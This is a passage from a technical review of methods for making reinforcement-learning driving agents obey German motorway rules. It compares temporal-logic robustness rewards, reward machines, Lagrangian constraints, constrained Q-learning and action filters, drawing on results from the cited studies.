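| 2 | 24.0 m | 37.1 m | −13.1 m |
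| 3 | 26.5 m | 31.5 m | −5.0 m |
| 4 | 30.0 m | 26.1 m | +3.9 m |
| 5 | 34.5 m | 20.8 m | +13.7 m |

The largest difference in the first four seconds is +3.9 m, so the ego vehicle meets the deadline with about 4 m to spare. With a three-second allowance, the robustness would be −5.0 m. Without an allowance, the rule would require a safe gap at all times, and the robustness would be the smallest value, −26.8 m.

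This last number depends only on the worst moment, so nothing the ego vehicle does afterwards can improve it. This is a weakness of robustness as a reward, because an agent that receives one value for the whole drive gets no credit for recovering quickly. The designer also has to put different quantities on a common scale, because "and" would otherwise compare a shortfall in metres with an excess in metres per second.

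#### Waiting for the result

Two seconds after the cut-in, the robustness of the rule is at least −13.1 m, the best value so far, but it could still rise. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* handles this with an algorithm that calculates lower and upper limits on the robustness at every step. Once the lower limit is above zero, the ego vehicle has certainly satisfied the formula.

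The designer could instead give the robustness as a reward at the end of the episode, but the agent would then receive very little feedback. In *TGPO*, Meng, Chen and Fan (2025) write that standard algorithms struggle with STL tasks because the reward is sparse in this way and because the tasks depend on history. Their method splits a formula into subgoals with times attached.

The distance rule by Maierhofer and colleagues avoids the wait by checking whether the vehicle ahead began to cut in during the last t_c seconds, which the simulator can do immediately from its record of the drive. This rule is also stricter than the formula above, which an agent could satisfy by restoring the gap for an instant and then closing it again.

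Rules that cover past steps can still confuse the agent. *RLRom*, by Gómez-Ruiz, Donzé and Dang, presents a tool that adds the robustness of chosen formulas to the agent's reward or observations. In their highway-env example, a formula about following distance covers the previous 15 steps. Its robustness was negative after step 20 because the car had been too close at several points between steps 10 and 20. An agent that receives this value as a reward is penalized for something it has already corrected, and it cannot tell why unless it also observes its recent past. Gómez-Ruiz and colleagues warn that such formulas can easily violate the Markov assumption, so their first experiments used formulas that covered only the present moment or a few steps.

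### Foreseeing a violation

Huang and colleagues used robustness as a reward to make a car react earlier to upcoming violations. They reasoned that a planner that looks only two seconds ahead detects a violation 2.1 seconds away too late for the car to adjust.

They chose three German motorway rules and ranked them:

1. Keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead.
2. Be in the right-most lane at a no-overtaking sign.
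3. Do not drive faster than the traffic to the left, except beside slow or queuing traffic.

They took the first and third rules from Maierhofer and colleagues and wrote the second themselves. The second rule is stricter than the StVO, which bans overtaking at such a sign but does not require every car to be in the rightmost lane.

#### A planner as the actor

Their method is a variant of actor-critic learning, in which one neural network (the actor) normally chooses the actions and another (the critic) estimates the return from each state. Huang and colleagues kept the critic but replaced the actor with a conventional motion planner. Twice a second, the planner generates possible paths for the next two seconds, discards those that are physically impossible or lead to a collision, and chooses the path with the lowest cost. The critic's estimate is part of this cost, which raises the cost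 of paths towards a likely violation.

The planner also makes early training easier. An untrained actor network steers at random, and because a motorway is long and narrow, this often takes the car off the road and ends the episode.

For training, they selected 100 scenarios from highD, a collection of drone recordings of German motorways. The recordings contain no signs prohibiting overtaking, so they added one to each scenario at a random position between 100 and 350 m along the road. They trained the critic on each rule separately for 20,000 steps, so the results do not show whether the ranking resolves a conflict between two rules.

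#### What the critic learned

In the test scene for the second rule, the sign stood at 300 m. A baseline planner without a critic used the immediate robustness of the rule, which fell sharply at 250 m because the baseline detected signs only from 50 m away. The critic's value began to fall at about 230 m, or 70 m before the sign. It fell earlier in the left lane than in the right, which makes sense because a car in the left lane needs more time to move over.

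The extra 20 m may not come entirely from learning, since the critic's input included signs up to 100 m away. The warning is also late for a motorway. A car at 30 m/s covers 70 m in 2.3 seconds and gains only 19 m on a lorry travelling at 22 m/s, little more than the length of an articulated lorry. A car that has just drawn level with the back of the lorry could not finish overtaking before the sign, and would have to brake and drop back.

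The results for the other two rules were mixed. Huang and colleagues measured how well the critic's estimates matched the actual returns, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For the safe-distance rule, the match rose to about 0.9, but the average reward per episode fell from about 300 to 150 early in training and did not recover.

The critic learned the third rule poorly. Its estimates fluctuated throughout training and varied erratically along the road. Whether the ego vehicle breaks this rule depends on the speeds of all the vehicles to its left. Huang and colleagues suggest that the critic needs more data and longer training to learn these interactions. They found the sign rule, which involves no other vehicles, the easiest to learn.

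Huang and colleagues report only training curves and maps of the critic's values, not violation rates, so it is unclear how much better the car followed traffic rules.

#### Why the agent needed a reward for progress

Using robustness alone as the reward unexpectedly made values fall near the destination. If an agent earns 1 per step for obeying a rule and the discount factor is 0.99, its value is about 63 with 100 steps to go, but only about 10 with 10 steps to go. The driving is just as good, but fewer steps remain in which to earn rewards. A planner that selects for high values would therefore avoid the destination. Huang and colleagues corrected this by adding a reward for progress, with a weight of 8 against 10 for robustness. The critic's value therefore combines lawfulness with progress, so a low value does not necessarily mean that the agent broke a rule.

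### Reward machines

A reward machine is a finite-state machine that tracks what has happened so far and sets the reward accordingly. It starts in one of a fixed set of states. At each time step, the program checks which of several events have occurred, such as "the car has stopped at a junction". These events determine the machine's next state, and each transition has a reward. The agent receives the machine's state along with the traffic scene. The reward depends only on this combined input, so it is Markovian again.

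Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with a simplified right-of-way rule. On an ordinary road, a car must stop at each junction for exactly one time unit. On a priority road, it must not stop. A snapshot of a car standing at a junction does not show how long it has been there, so the machine uses four states:

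- **Priority road.** If the car stops at a junction, the machine moves to the violation state.
- **Ordinary road.** If the car drives through a junction without stopping, the machine moves to the violation state. If the car stops, the machine moves to the stopped state.
- **Stopped.** If the car remains stopped for another time unit, the machine moves to the violation state. If the car drives on, the machine returns to one of the first two states, depending on which road the car takes.
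- **Violation.** The machine stays here until the episode ends, and the agent can no longer earn anything.

The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching its destination without a violation, and nothing otherwise.

A reward machine can also speed up learning. One algorithm keeps a separate set of Q-values for each machine state and updates all of them after every step, because it can calculate the reward the same action would have received in each state. When the car stops at a junction, the agent learns both that stopping is right on an ordinary road and that it is wrong on a priority road. Xu and colleagues had the agent infer the reward machine from the rewards it received. Their agent found the best policy within 100,000 training steps, while agents using two other methods still received almost no reward after as many as two million.

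#### A machine for cut-ins

The same approach works for the distance rule. In this illustration, a breach costs 1 per step and the allowance is four seconds:

| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Another car cuts in and leaves too short a gap | Recovering | 0 |
| Normal | The gap becomes too short in any other way | In breach | −1 |
| Recovering | The gap reaches the safe distance | Normal | 0 |
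| Recovering | Four seconds have passed | In breach | −1 |
| In breach | The gap is still too short | In breach | −1 |
| In breach | The gap reaches the safe distance | Normal | 0 |

The two drivers 22 m behind another car are now in different machine states. The first is recovering and receives no penalty, while the tailgater receives a penalty of 1 per step. Adding a second exception, for sudden braking by the car ahead, would take only one more event.

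A finite-state machine can count time only by using a separate state for each step. The table shows recovering as one state, but it is really four if the simulator runs once per second, and forty if it runs ten times per second. The designer must also write the program that detects the events. According to Krug and Neider (2026), users have to do this by hand for every new environment and task, which makes reward machines hard to use with common software. Their alternative applies formulas directly to the ordinary observations.

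#### Combining the two on a simulated motorway

*On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* uses STL formulas as the events of a reward machine, so that the formulas count the time and the machine needs few states. Its motorway agent in highway-env has three goals: avoid collisions, drive fast and prefer the right lane. Three of the formulas detect behaviour that has gone on for too long:

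| Event | Condition |
|---|---|
| Tailgating | A car ahead has been too close for 10 steps in a row |
| Driving slowly | The speed has not exceeded 25 m/s for 10 steps |
| Staying left | The ego vehicle has been out of the right lane for 10 steps |

An agent that pulls out to pass a slower car avoids a penalty if it returns to the right lane within nine steps. At the tenth step, "staying left" becomes true and the penalty applies. The designers can therefore make an exception for overtaking without defining it. "Tailgating" works the same way after a cut-in, because the agent has time to restore the gap before the event occurs. The designers can also use the machine to withhold the reward for speed while the agent is dangerously close to another car.

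A time limit is only a rough substitute for the legal exceptions. Passing a long column of lorries can take more than ten steps, and the limit would then penalise the agent for driving lawfully. The agent could also break the law without a penalty by returning to the right lane for a single step and pulling out again.

During training, the researchers tested the agent in 100 episodes after every 100,000 steps. The lower they set the reward for staying left, the more often the agent met their target for using the right lane. But the target is easy to meet. An agent needs only one uninterrupted stretch of about 15 steps in the right lane, starting within the first 85 steps, so it could spend most of a 100-step drive further left and still pass.

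Two simpler tasks provide clearer evidence that the combination helps. In the first, an agent on a grid had to pick up a key and then open a door. With the reward machine, it earned an average reward of about 0.95 or more on every grid size from 6 × 6 to 12 × 12. Without the reward machine, the average ranged from 0.97 on the 7 × 7 grid to about 0.2 on the 6 × 6 and 12 × 12 grids.

In the second, an agent had to balance a pole on a cart while moving first to an area on the left and then to one on the right. In some training runs, the agent stayed on the left for the smaller reward and ended with a total of about 800. The researchers then wrote an STL formula for "stuck on the left for 300 steps" and ended the episode whenever it became true. With this change, all ten training runs reached about 3,000. The same method might help a driving agent that has learned to sit behind a lorry indefinitely.

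### Lawful exceptions

In Germany, drivers may generally not cross a solid line, but they may do so to get past an obstacle that blocks their lane. *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions* (Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues, 2024) presents 1,000 such scenes, built in CARLA. In each, an object blocks an 80 m route, and the agent has to leave its lane, pass the object and return.

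#### A weight that depends on the situation

The reward is based on a rulebook with two levels. Avoiding collisions is on the upper level, and staying in the lane and staying on the road are on the lower one. Bogdoll and colleagues turn these levels into weights:

| Rule | Normal weight | Weight near an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions | 1 | 1 |
| Stay in the lane | 1 | 0.1 |
| Stay on the road | 1 | 0.1 |

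The two lower penalties grow with the distance the car drives while breaking the rule. The agent also earns a reward of 60 for reaching the end of the route in its own lane, or 10 for reaching it in the wrong lane.

Qin (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Controlled Traffic Rule Exceptions*, the master's thesis on which the paper draws, gives further details. The lower weights apply when the planned path begins or ends within 10 m of the obstacle, and the lane penalty is also multiplied by the car's sideways distance from its lane. If the car drives 20 m at a sideways distance of 3.5 m, the penalty at the normal weight is

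20 × 3.5 = 70

This is more than the 60 for finishing. Near an obstacle, the penalty is only 7, so passing is clearly worthwhile.

A designer could instead write the exception into the rule and remove the lane penalty completely while the lane is blocked, as Esterle and colleagues' form of a rule would suggest. While the exception lasted, the agent would then have no reason to keep its detour short. A weight of 0.1 still penalises every metre driven outside the lane.

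#### Results

The agent received images of the road from above, each 128 × 128 pixels. Bogdoll and colleagues compared two ways of controlling the car. In one, the agent set the acceleration and steering directly. In the other, it chose one of up to seven sideways positions, a program calculated a smooth path to that position, and a controller followed the path at a roughly constant speed. The agent trained for 40,000 steps, the first 3,000 without obstacles.

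With direct control, the agents almost never completed the route, and the rulebook made no clear difference. Planning a path improved the results greatly, and adding the rulebook improved them further. Qin set aside 200 of the 1,000 scenes for testing and reports that the agent with both completed more than 70% of its test episodes. Each test during training covered only 20 episodes, so one episode changed the result by five percentage points. The rulebook's benefit is therefore less certain than that of path planning.

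The successful agent did not always use the exception. In one scene, the obstacle stood near the edge of the road, and the car passed it without breaking any rule. When the agent failed, it usually moved back into its lane too early and hit the obstacle. The lane penalty may have contributed, because it favors a quick return. In other failures, the agent changed lanes too late, or left the road and hit something beside it.

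The simulator sent the reward function a signal when an obstacle was near. The agent did not receive this signal and had to learn from the images when leaving the lane carried only a small penalty. This was possible because the obstacle was visible. If an exception depended on something the agent could not observe, such as a police officer's instruction outside the camera's view, the change in reward weights would appear random to the agent.

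The scenes also leave out much of what makes this exception difficult. None of the three rules requires the car to give way to oncoming traffic, and the car moves at a constant speed, so it cannot wait behind the obstacle for a gap. Qin tested only speeds of 20 to 30 km/h and chose the 10 m limit largely by intuition. On a motorway, a car at 108 km/h covers 10 m in a third of a second, so the designer would have to relax the lane rule much earlier.

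## Constraints and action filters in place of penalties

When breaking a rule carries a penalty, the agent still breaks the rule whenever it gains more reward than the penalty takes away, as in the earlier example of passing a slow car on the right. The designer can raise the penalty, but has to know the most reward a violation could gain to set it high enough.

An agent can also keep breaking a rule because it never learns to follow it. Dagda and colleagues gave their model no reward for progress, so it had little to gain from tailgating. During fine-tuning, its failure rate on speed checks fell below 0.1% with the best of their three algorithms, but its failure rate on distance checks fluctuated between 8% and 16% with all three, with no clear improvement.

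Constraints and action filters set limits on an agent's behavior instead of penalizing it for breaking rules. Delavari and colleagues recommend either building traffic law into the learning objective or enforcing it through a separate layer of constraints.

### Limits on average behaviour

The mildest kind of constraint keeps the penalty but lets the algorithm choose its size. Suppose the designer allows the agent to break the keep-right rule for at most 2% of its driving time. The cost c is 1 in every step of a breach and 0 otherwise, and the agent learns from

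r̂ = r − λ · c

After each batch of episodes, the algorithm adjusts the multiplier λ:

new λ = λ + α · (measured violation share − limit)

If the agent breaks the rule 6% of the time and α is 5, λ rises by 0.2. If it breaks the rule only 1% of the time, λ drops by 0.05, but never below zero. This is called a Lagrangian method, after the multipliers mathematicians use to solve problems with constraints.

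In *How to Learn from Risk* (2022), Schmidt, Rietsch and colleagues explain the advantage of an adjustable multiplier, λ, over a fixed weight, which makes the agent too cautious if it is too high and too reckless if it is too low. The method is hard to use with a DQN, which learns from stored experience, because rewards stored under an old λ are out of date as soon as λ changes. Schmidt and colleagues therefore trained one network to estimate the utility of each action and another to estimate its risk, and combined the two using the current λ. *CRLLK* (2025) applies multipliers to lane-keeping, with one for leaving the lane and one for collisions, and reports tests in simulation and in the real world.

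The limit applies to average behaviour, so the agent can still choose when to break the rule. A limit of two per cent allows an average of 72 seconds of violations per hour, and the agent will use that time for the breaches that gain it the most reward.

Training may also fail to bring the agent within the limit. Schmidt and colleagues allowed crashes in at most 0.1% of episodes. Their agent had no crashes in five of six SUMO scenarios, but on an ordinary stretch of motorway it crashed in 18% of episodes, about as often as a plain DQN (20%). In the merging scenario it avoided crashes but had an average return of only 5. Reaching the destination added 100 to the return, so the agent probably rarely completed the merge.

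### Removing forbidden actions from the value update

Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Multi Time-scale Constraints in Model-free Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, forbid individual actions instead of limiting an average. Their method, constrained Q-learning, differs from ordinary Q-learning in one respect. When it looks for the best next action, it considers only permitted ones:

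1. The program takes a recorded step, consisting of a state s, an action a, a reward r and a new state s′.
2. It checks every action available in s′ against the constraints and discards the forbidden ones.
3. It finds the highest Q-value among the remaining actions, discounts it and adds r.
4. It moves Q(s, a) towards the result.

When the trained agent drives, it also chooses the permitted action with the highest Q-value.

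Checking the actions only while the agent is driving can go wrong, as an abstract example from Kalweit and colleagues shows. Their numbers also fit a motorway scene. Suppose the ego vehicle is in the right lane of three, and a slow car is ahead in the middle lane. Staying right and passing the slow car gives a return of 2, staying right and holding back beside it gives 0.5, and moving to the left lane in good time and passing there gives 1.

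| Method | Learned value of staying right | What the agent does | Actual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 2 | Passes on the right | 2, illegally |
| Check only while driving | 2 | Stays right, then has to hold back | 0.5 |
| Check in the update as well | 0.5 | Moves to the left lane early | 1 |

If the check applies only while driving, the agent stays on the right because its learned values include a pass that the check will block. Constrained Q-learning keeps the value of that illegal pass from affecting the earlier decision. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) uses the same restriction for aircraft control and gives the same reason.

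#### The three constraints

Kalweit and colleagues' agent decides every two seconds whether to stay in its lane, move left or move right. A conventional controller in SUMO handles speed and following distance. The reward depends only on how close the agent's speed is to its desired speed, and everything else is a constraint.

The keep-right constraint has two parts, both based on how long the agent would take to reach the next vehicle at its desired speed:

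- The agent must move right if it would take more than 10 seconds both in its own lane and in the lane to its right.
- The agent may not move left if it would take more than 10 seconds both in its own lane and in the lane to its left.

For an agent with a desired speed of 30 m/s among lorries driving at 22 m/s, 10 seconds corresponds to a gap of 80 m. Kalweit and colleagues give the German value as 20 seconds, or 160 m, although the StVO contains no such number. The condition needs no exception for dense traffic, because the gaps there are too short for it to apply. It also lets an agent stay in its lane while closing on a slower car ahead. Otherwise the agent would have to move right and might then pass that car on the wrong side.

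The safety constraint forbids a lane change if SUMO's own check finds it unsafe or if there is no lane to move into. If the keep-right constraint requires a change that the safety constraint forbids, the safety constraint takes priority.

The comfort constraint allows at most two lane changes in 10 seconds. The count depends on what the agent does next, not only on the current scene, so the network also predicts the number of lane changes over the next five decisions. It learns this five-decision forecast by adding 1 if the present action is a lane change, or 0 if not, to the four-decision forecast from the next state. The forecast is not discounted, so the designer can set the limit as a plain number of lane changes.

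#### Comparison with penalties

Kalweit and colleagues trained all their agents on the same 500,000 recorded steps. The controller that produced them changed lanes at random and obeyed only the safety constraint. They compared constrained Q-learning with three alternatives:

- reward penalties for changing lanes and for driving further left;
- penalties in the formula that measures the network's error during training, which they count as a Lagrangian method, although the weights stay fixed;
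- a check on the actions only while driving.

Each of the two penalty methods was tried with 50 random sets of weights. The agents either drove fast but often broke the constraints, or rarely broke them but drove slowly. In tests with 20 to 80 vehicles, averaged over ten training runs, only the constrained Q-learning agent obeyed the constraints while driving close to the desired speed. The agent whose actions were checked only while driving did not change lanes in any run.

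The comparison with reward penalties is not quite fair. Those penalties grew with every lane the agent was away from the right, even during a lawful overtake, so constrained Q-learning may have done better partly because its keep-right condition was better. The penalties in the error formula used the same conditions as constrained Q-learning and still did worse, which is stronger evidence for the method.

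The constrained agent did not comply perfectly either. It exceeded the limit on lane changes in 3.1% of its decisions on average, because the constraint relied on learned forecasts that were sometimes wrong.

The method also worked with recordings of real drivers. Kalweit and colleagues extracted about 20,000 steps, including some 5,000 lane changes, from the highD recordings of German motorways. An agent trained on these steps did as well as one trained in simulation when tested in simulated traffic of up to 40 vehicles, but did worse with 50 or more.

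### Adding the German rule to an existing driving style

The constraint is separate from the reward, so a designer can add it to a driving style that an agent has copied from demonstrations. Kalweit, Werling and colleagues tested this in *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints* (2020), using demonstrations from a simulated driver that was not required to keep right. They compare the task to bringing an American driving style to German motorways.

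Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour. This version assumes that the demonstrator picks better actions more often, according to a fixed formula. If the demonstrator chooses one action three times as often as another in the same situation, the Q-value of the first is higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. The algorithm calculates a reward for each action from these differences, then applies the constrained update to that reward, this time with a keep-right threshold of 20 seconds.

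The researchers tested the agent in 260 scenes on a three-lane motorway with 30 to 90 vehicles. Across five training runs, it never violated the keep-right constraint, partly because it could choose only actions that passed the same keep-right check. Its speed is more informative, because it shows that the agent could obey the rule and still drive almost as fast as the demonstrator.

Kalweit and colleagues report that the agent drove well after learning from only 1,000 recorded steps, or about half an hour of demonstrations. A constrained agent that learned from the demonstrator's true reward drove much worse after the same number of training iterations. They suggest that the inferred reward makes learning faster because it already reflects the long-term effects of each action.

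### Action filters

A designer can add an action filter to an agent without changing how it learns. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey of such methods, distinguishes three types. Suppose an agent wants to accelerate at 2 m/s², but anything above 0.5 m/s² would bring it too close to the car ahead:

- Masking removes the forbidden actions before the agent chooses.
- Replacement swaps the forbidden action for a safe one, such as gentle braking.
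- Projection changes the action to the nearest safe one, here 0.5 m/s².

Replacement did best in the survey's benchmarks. Masking suits agents with a short list of actions, such as Wolf and colleagues' five.

If a filter silently replaces an action, the agent gets no signal that its own choice was bad and may keep proposing it. *Autonomous Driving using Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2019) combines a filter with a penalty to address this. Its supervisor predicts whether nearby drivers will change lanes and keeps the ego vehicle in its lane if a change would be unsafe. It then stores the rejected lane change with a penalty, so the agent learns from the unsafe choice without carrying it out.

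Filters can enforce some of the motorway rules directly. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an earlier system that masks lane changes that lead to passing on the right or cut off faster traffic, and reports that the mask sped up learning in merging tests. In *Graph-Based Autonomous Driving with Traffic-Rule-Enhanced Curriculum Learning*, Peiss, Wohlgemuth and colleagues (2023) note that a designer can enforce a simple rule like a speed limit with either a mask or a penalty, but that the penalty is "not provably safe".

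A filter guarantees only the condition it checks. The one in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) prevents collisions in highway-env by enforcing a gap of 20 m. At 30 m/s, that is a headway of two-thirds of a second, well within the range where German fines rise sharply. Filters that plan ahead for every possible situation also grow quickly as lanes and speeds are added. This one took 0.1 seconds to compute for two lanes and a fixed speed, but 50 seconds for three lanes and a variable speed, when it was about 650 times as large.

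### A distance reward combined with a filter

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026) used the same distance rule in both a reward and a filter, then removed each in turn. Their agent drove in CARLA and chose among four actions: faster, slower, idle (keep the current speed) and change lane.

The rule requires a braking-based safe distance to four vehicles, namely the ones ahead and behind in the ego vehicle's own lane and in the neighbouring lane. The reward comes from a reward machine with four states:

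| | Distances safe | A distance too short |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping lane (checks only the car ahead) | Speed ÷ desired speed | 0 |
| Changing lane (checks all four vehicles) | Speed ÷ desired speed | 0 |

If the ego vehicle is close behind a slower car and cannot change lanes safely, its desired speed drops to that car's speed, so it can earn the full reward by staying behind. The machine needs little memory because the current scene and the target lane determine its state. It works much like a priority switch with speed as a bonus. The agent loses at most 1 per step for being too close.

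The filter uses the same distances to decide which actions to permit:

| The ego vehicle is too close to | Permitted actions |
|---|---|
| No other vehicle | All four |
| The car ahead | Slower, change lane |
| The car behind | Faster, idle, change lane |
| A car in the neighbouring lane | Faster, idle, slower |
| The cars ahead and behind | Change lane |
| The cars ahead and behind, and a car in the neighbouring lane | Idle |

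In the last case no action is safe, and the system keeps its speed because it has to do something.

When the filter rejects an action, another network selects from the remaining actions. The system has eleven networks, called "experts": one trained on all four actions, four on three actions each, and six on two each. If the first network selects "faster" and the filter rejects it, the network trained on the other three actions selects next, and so on. The filter also checks the random actions that the agent tries during training.

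#### Results

Yan and colleagues compared the system with several others, in ordinary two-lane traffic and in an adversarial test where cars in the neighbouring lane sometimes forced their way in. The table gives the share of episodes without a collision:

| System | Ordinary traffic | Adversarial test |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DQN | 8.6% | 5.0% |
| Lagrangian DQN | 96.9% | 37.9% |
| DQN with a rule-based driver that takes over in danger | 89.1% | 78.1% |
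| Simple filter | 100% | 38.0% |
| Simple filter with the mapping module | 100% | 87.5% |
| Full system | 100% | 92.9% |

The simple filter has only one network and checks actions in order of Q-value, highest first, until one passes. In ordinary traffic, it prevented collisions as well as the full system did.

The mapping module counts another car in both lanes when it is close to the line between them. The module can also send the ego vehicle back to its old lane while it is crossing the line. This matters in the adversarial test, where a filter that waits until a car has fully changed lanes reacts too late.

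The researchers then removed one part of the full system at a time and repeated the adversarial test:

| Version | Episodes without a collision | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 92.9% | 155 |
| Without the reward machine | 87.1% | 70 |
| Without the experts and filter | 38.8% | 26 |
| Without the mapping module | 37.7% | −83 |

Removing the experts and the filter lowered performance by 54 percentage points, and removing the reward machine lowered it by about 6. The eleven networks themselves may not have added much, since the full system without the reward machine scored 87.1%, compared with 87.5% for the simple filter with the mapping module.

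The reward had a larger effect on how the car drove when it did not crash. The score counts speed and safe gaps equally and subtracts up to 320 points for a crash. Without the reward machine, the score fell by 85 points, of which at most 19 came from penalties for the extra crashes. Most of the loss must then have come from slower driving, shorter gaps or episodes that ended early.

When Yan and colleagues removed the reward machine, the filter still enforced the same distances, so the results do not show how the agent would have behaved without the rule. They therefore do not establish that a distance reward is almost useless for safety. The version without the filter is the better test of the reward, and it crashed in most adversarial episodes.

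A filter also cannot guide a car to its destination. In a test where the ego vehicle had to leave the motorway, it avoided collisions in 99.7% of episodes with the simple filter but took the exit in only 42.3%. With the full system, it took the exit in 80.2%.

#### How far this applies to a motorway

The ego vehicle drove at no more than 10 m/s (36 km/h), and the other cars started at 5 to 6 m/s. With the braking values used earlier, two cars at 10 m/s need a gap of about 12 m, compared with 49 m at 30 m/s. The agent could detect other vehicles up to 50 m away. At 30 m/s behind a lorry driving at 22 m/s, the safe distance is about 75 m, so a filter with this range would detect the lorry too late. The simulator also supplied positions and speeds without sensor errors.

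The system covers only one of the four German rules. Its reward has no term for keeping right, and its filter permits passing on either side. Even with its collision protection, the full system crashed in 13.4% of episodes in an adversarial test on three lanes.

### Where a penalty works better

Constraints and filters depend on having the correct conditions. For example, Kalweit and colleagues' keep-right constraint makes the agent move right whenever the gaps are long enough. It has no exception for a car about to join from a ramp, although Maierhofer and colleagues' rules forbid moving right in that case. An agent with a small keep-right penalty could stay in its lane and accept the penalty, but the constrained agent has to move right unless the safety check stops it.

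They also need at least one permitted action at every moment, and other drivers can leave the agent with none. In the earlier cut-in example, a car pulls in 22 m ahead of the ego vehicle, with both driving at 30 m/s. If the filter permits only actions that restore the safe distance within a second, the agent has to brake at about 4.4 m/s² or harder. If the car pulls in only 10 m ahead, even braking at the full 6 m/s² leaves the gap almost 3 m too short after a second, so the filter rejects every action. The designer has to write a fallback for such cases, like Yan and colleagues' "idle". A penalty that grows with the shortfall needs no fallback, because it still ranks the actions when all of them leave the gap too short.

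The same problem develops more slowly in merging. A 5 m car that must keep 48.75 m clear both in front and behind needs a gap of 102.5 m. If the cars in the right lane are 80 m apart, a strict filter will hold the ego vehicle in the acceleration lane until the lane ends. With a penalty, the vehicle can accept short gaps for a few seconds and then drop back.

Sometimes a car should break a rule. Bogdoll and colleagues' agent could leave its lane to get past an obstacle because the penalty for doing so was small at that point. A filter that forbids leaving the lane would keep the car behind the obstacle indefinitely. The designer can write this exception into the filter, but has to think of every such case in advance. Filters with a proof of safety also require knowledge of formal verification, according to the survey of provably safe methods.

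### Choosing a method for each motorway rule

A filter is a good choice if the program can detect from the current scene that an action would break the rule, a safe alternative is always available, and there is rarely a good reason to break the rule. If obeying the rule also takes planning, the designer should build the same check into the value update. A penalty is better if other drivers can cause the agent to break the rule, or if the exceptions are too vague to write down.

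The ban on moving from the motorway into the acceleration lane is the rule best suited to an action filter. It concerns a single action, the lane types show when it applies, and the agent can always stay in its lane. With a DQN, the designer can include the ban in the update with almost no extra work, so the agent does not plan to pass a queue by using the acceleration lane.

The rule against overtaking on the right needs a constraint in the value update, because the agent has to slow down or move left well before it draws level with the other car. The constraint should cover only the agent's own actions, such as accelerating past a car on its left. If that car slows down, the agent can break the rule without doing anything, and a small penalty is enough to make it adjust its speed gently.

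For keeping right, Kalweit and colleagues' results support using a constraint, but the exceptions in the StVO are vague. A designer could combine a constraint with a penalty, much as the DLR project tests separately for certain and possible violations. The constraint would apply only when the right lane is clearly free, for instance for 20 seconds or more with no ramp nearby. If the lane is free for only 10 to 20 seconds, a small penalty would encourage the agent to move over without forcing it.

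The minimum distance needs two thresholds. Cut-ins and merging make some breaches unavoidable, so driving closer than the legal distance should incur a penalty that grows with the shortfall. A filter should take over at a shorter distance, where braking can only just prevent a crash. The designer has to calculate this shorter distance for motorway speeds and make sure the sensors have enough range to apply it.

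## Training the agent and measuring whether it obeys

Wolf and colleagues trained agents with a reward based on the German motorway rules, then checked how well the agents kept those rules. They describe the training in enough detail to follow it step by step. The agents mostly drove as intended, but the tests were short, and the experiment does not show how much of this behaviour came from the rule terms in the reward.

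### What the agent has to observe

The agent must observe whatever each penalty depends on, which differs between the four motorway rules:

| Rule | What the state must contain |
|---|---|
| Keep right | The ego vehicle's lane, and the gaps and relative speeds in the lane to its right |
| Do not overtake on the right | The positions and relative speeds of vehicles in the lanes to the left |
| Keep a minimum distance | The ego vehicle's speed, and the gap and relative speed of the vehicle ahead |
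| Acceleration lane | The type of each lane and the distance to its end |

Wolf and colleagues arrange this information in a grid, with a row for each lane and a column for each position ahead of or behind the ego vehicle. Lanes are numbered from the right, so a 0 means that the agent is in the right-most lane. A special value marks missing vehicles and lanes. The grid also contains each vehicle's heading and sideways position in its lane. A car that drifts towards the line and turns slightly is probably about to change lanes, so the agent can make room early. The grid is the same size on every road, so one network can drive on both ordinary motorways and merging sections.

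This agent observes too little to apply some legal exceptions. Maierhofer and colleagues' exception for queues depends on three slow vehicles ahead in the left lane, but the agent observes at most two vehicles ahead in each lane. An allowance for cut-ins requires a record of the last few seconds, which the agent also lacks.

### Two million steps of practice

The agent is a DQN with four hidden layers of 512, 512, 256 and 64 neurons, and one output for each of its five actions. Every time step produces a record of the state, the action, the reward and the new state. The program keeps up to 500,000 of these. Once it has 50,000, it draws 32 at random after every fourth step and adjusts the network to fit them. Over the maximum of 2 million steps, it makes about 490,000 adjustments and uses each record about eight times on average.

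At first, all the agent's actions are random, but the random share falls steadily to 10% over 500,000 steps and stays there. Early in training, an agent in the right-hand lane has a one in five chance of trying to leave the road at each decision, which counts as a crash. If every crash sent the agent back to the start of the course, it would rarely reach the rest of the road. Wolf and colleagues therefore end the episode after a crash but keep the simulation running, so the next episode begins immediately with the ego vehicle at the same place and speed.

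An episode also ends after 200 steps or at the end of the course. After a crash, the agent's return is just the reward for that step, but at the end of the course the learning algorithm still adds the estimated value of the next state, as if the drive continued. Otherwise the agent could learn to treat the end of the course as a goal. Huang and colleagues had the opposite problem, because their values fell near the destination, where few rewards were left to earn.

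Each time the simulation resets, it draws a new departure time, starting lane, speed and desired speed. This variety helps the agent learn the rules. An agent that always started in the right-hand lane would get little practice at moving back into it, and one whose desired speed was always 80 km/h would rarely need to overtake.

Wolf and colleagues trained one agent on a straight motorway with several lanes, one on a motorway with an on-ramp, and one on both. The third agent switched between the two roads after every episode. All three agents had a limit of 2 million steps, so the third had less practice on each road.

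### Results on the motorway and the ramp

After training, Wolf and colleagues ran each agent 100 times on each road it had trained on, and stopped a run if the agent crashed:

| | Motorway agent | Merging agent | Combined agent, motorway | Combined agent, merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a crash | 2% | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Distance between crashes | 98.4 km | 29.0 km | 75.9 km | 7.2 km |
| Violation time share | 1.52% | 0.87% | 1.62% | 0.5% |
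| Time in the right-most lane | 64.1% | 88.0% | 57.1% | 87.8% |
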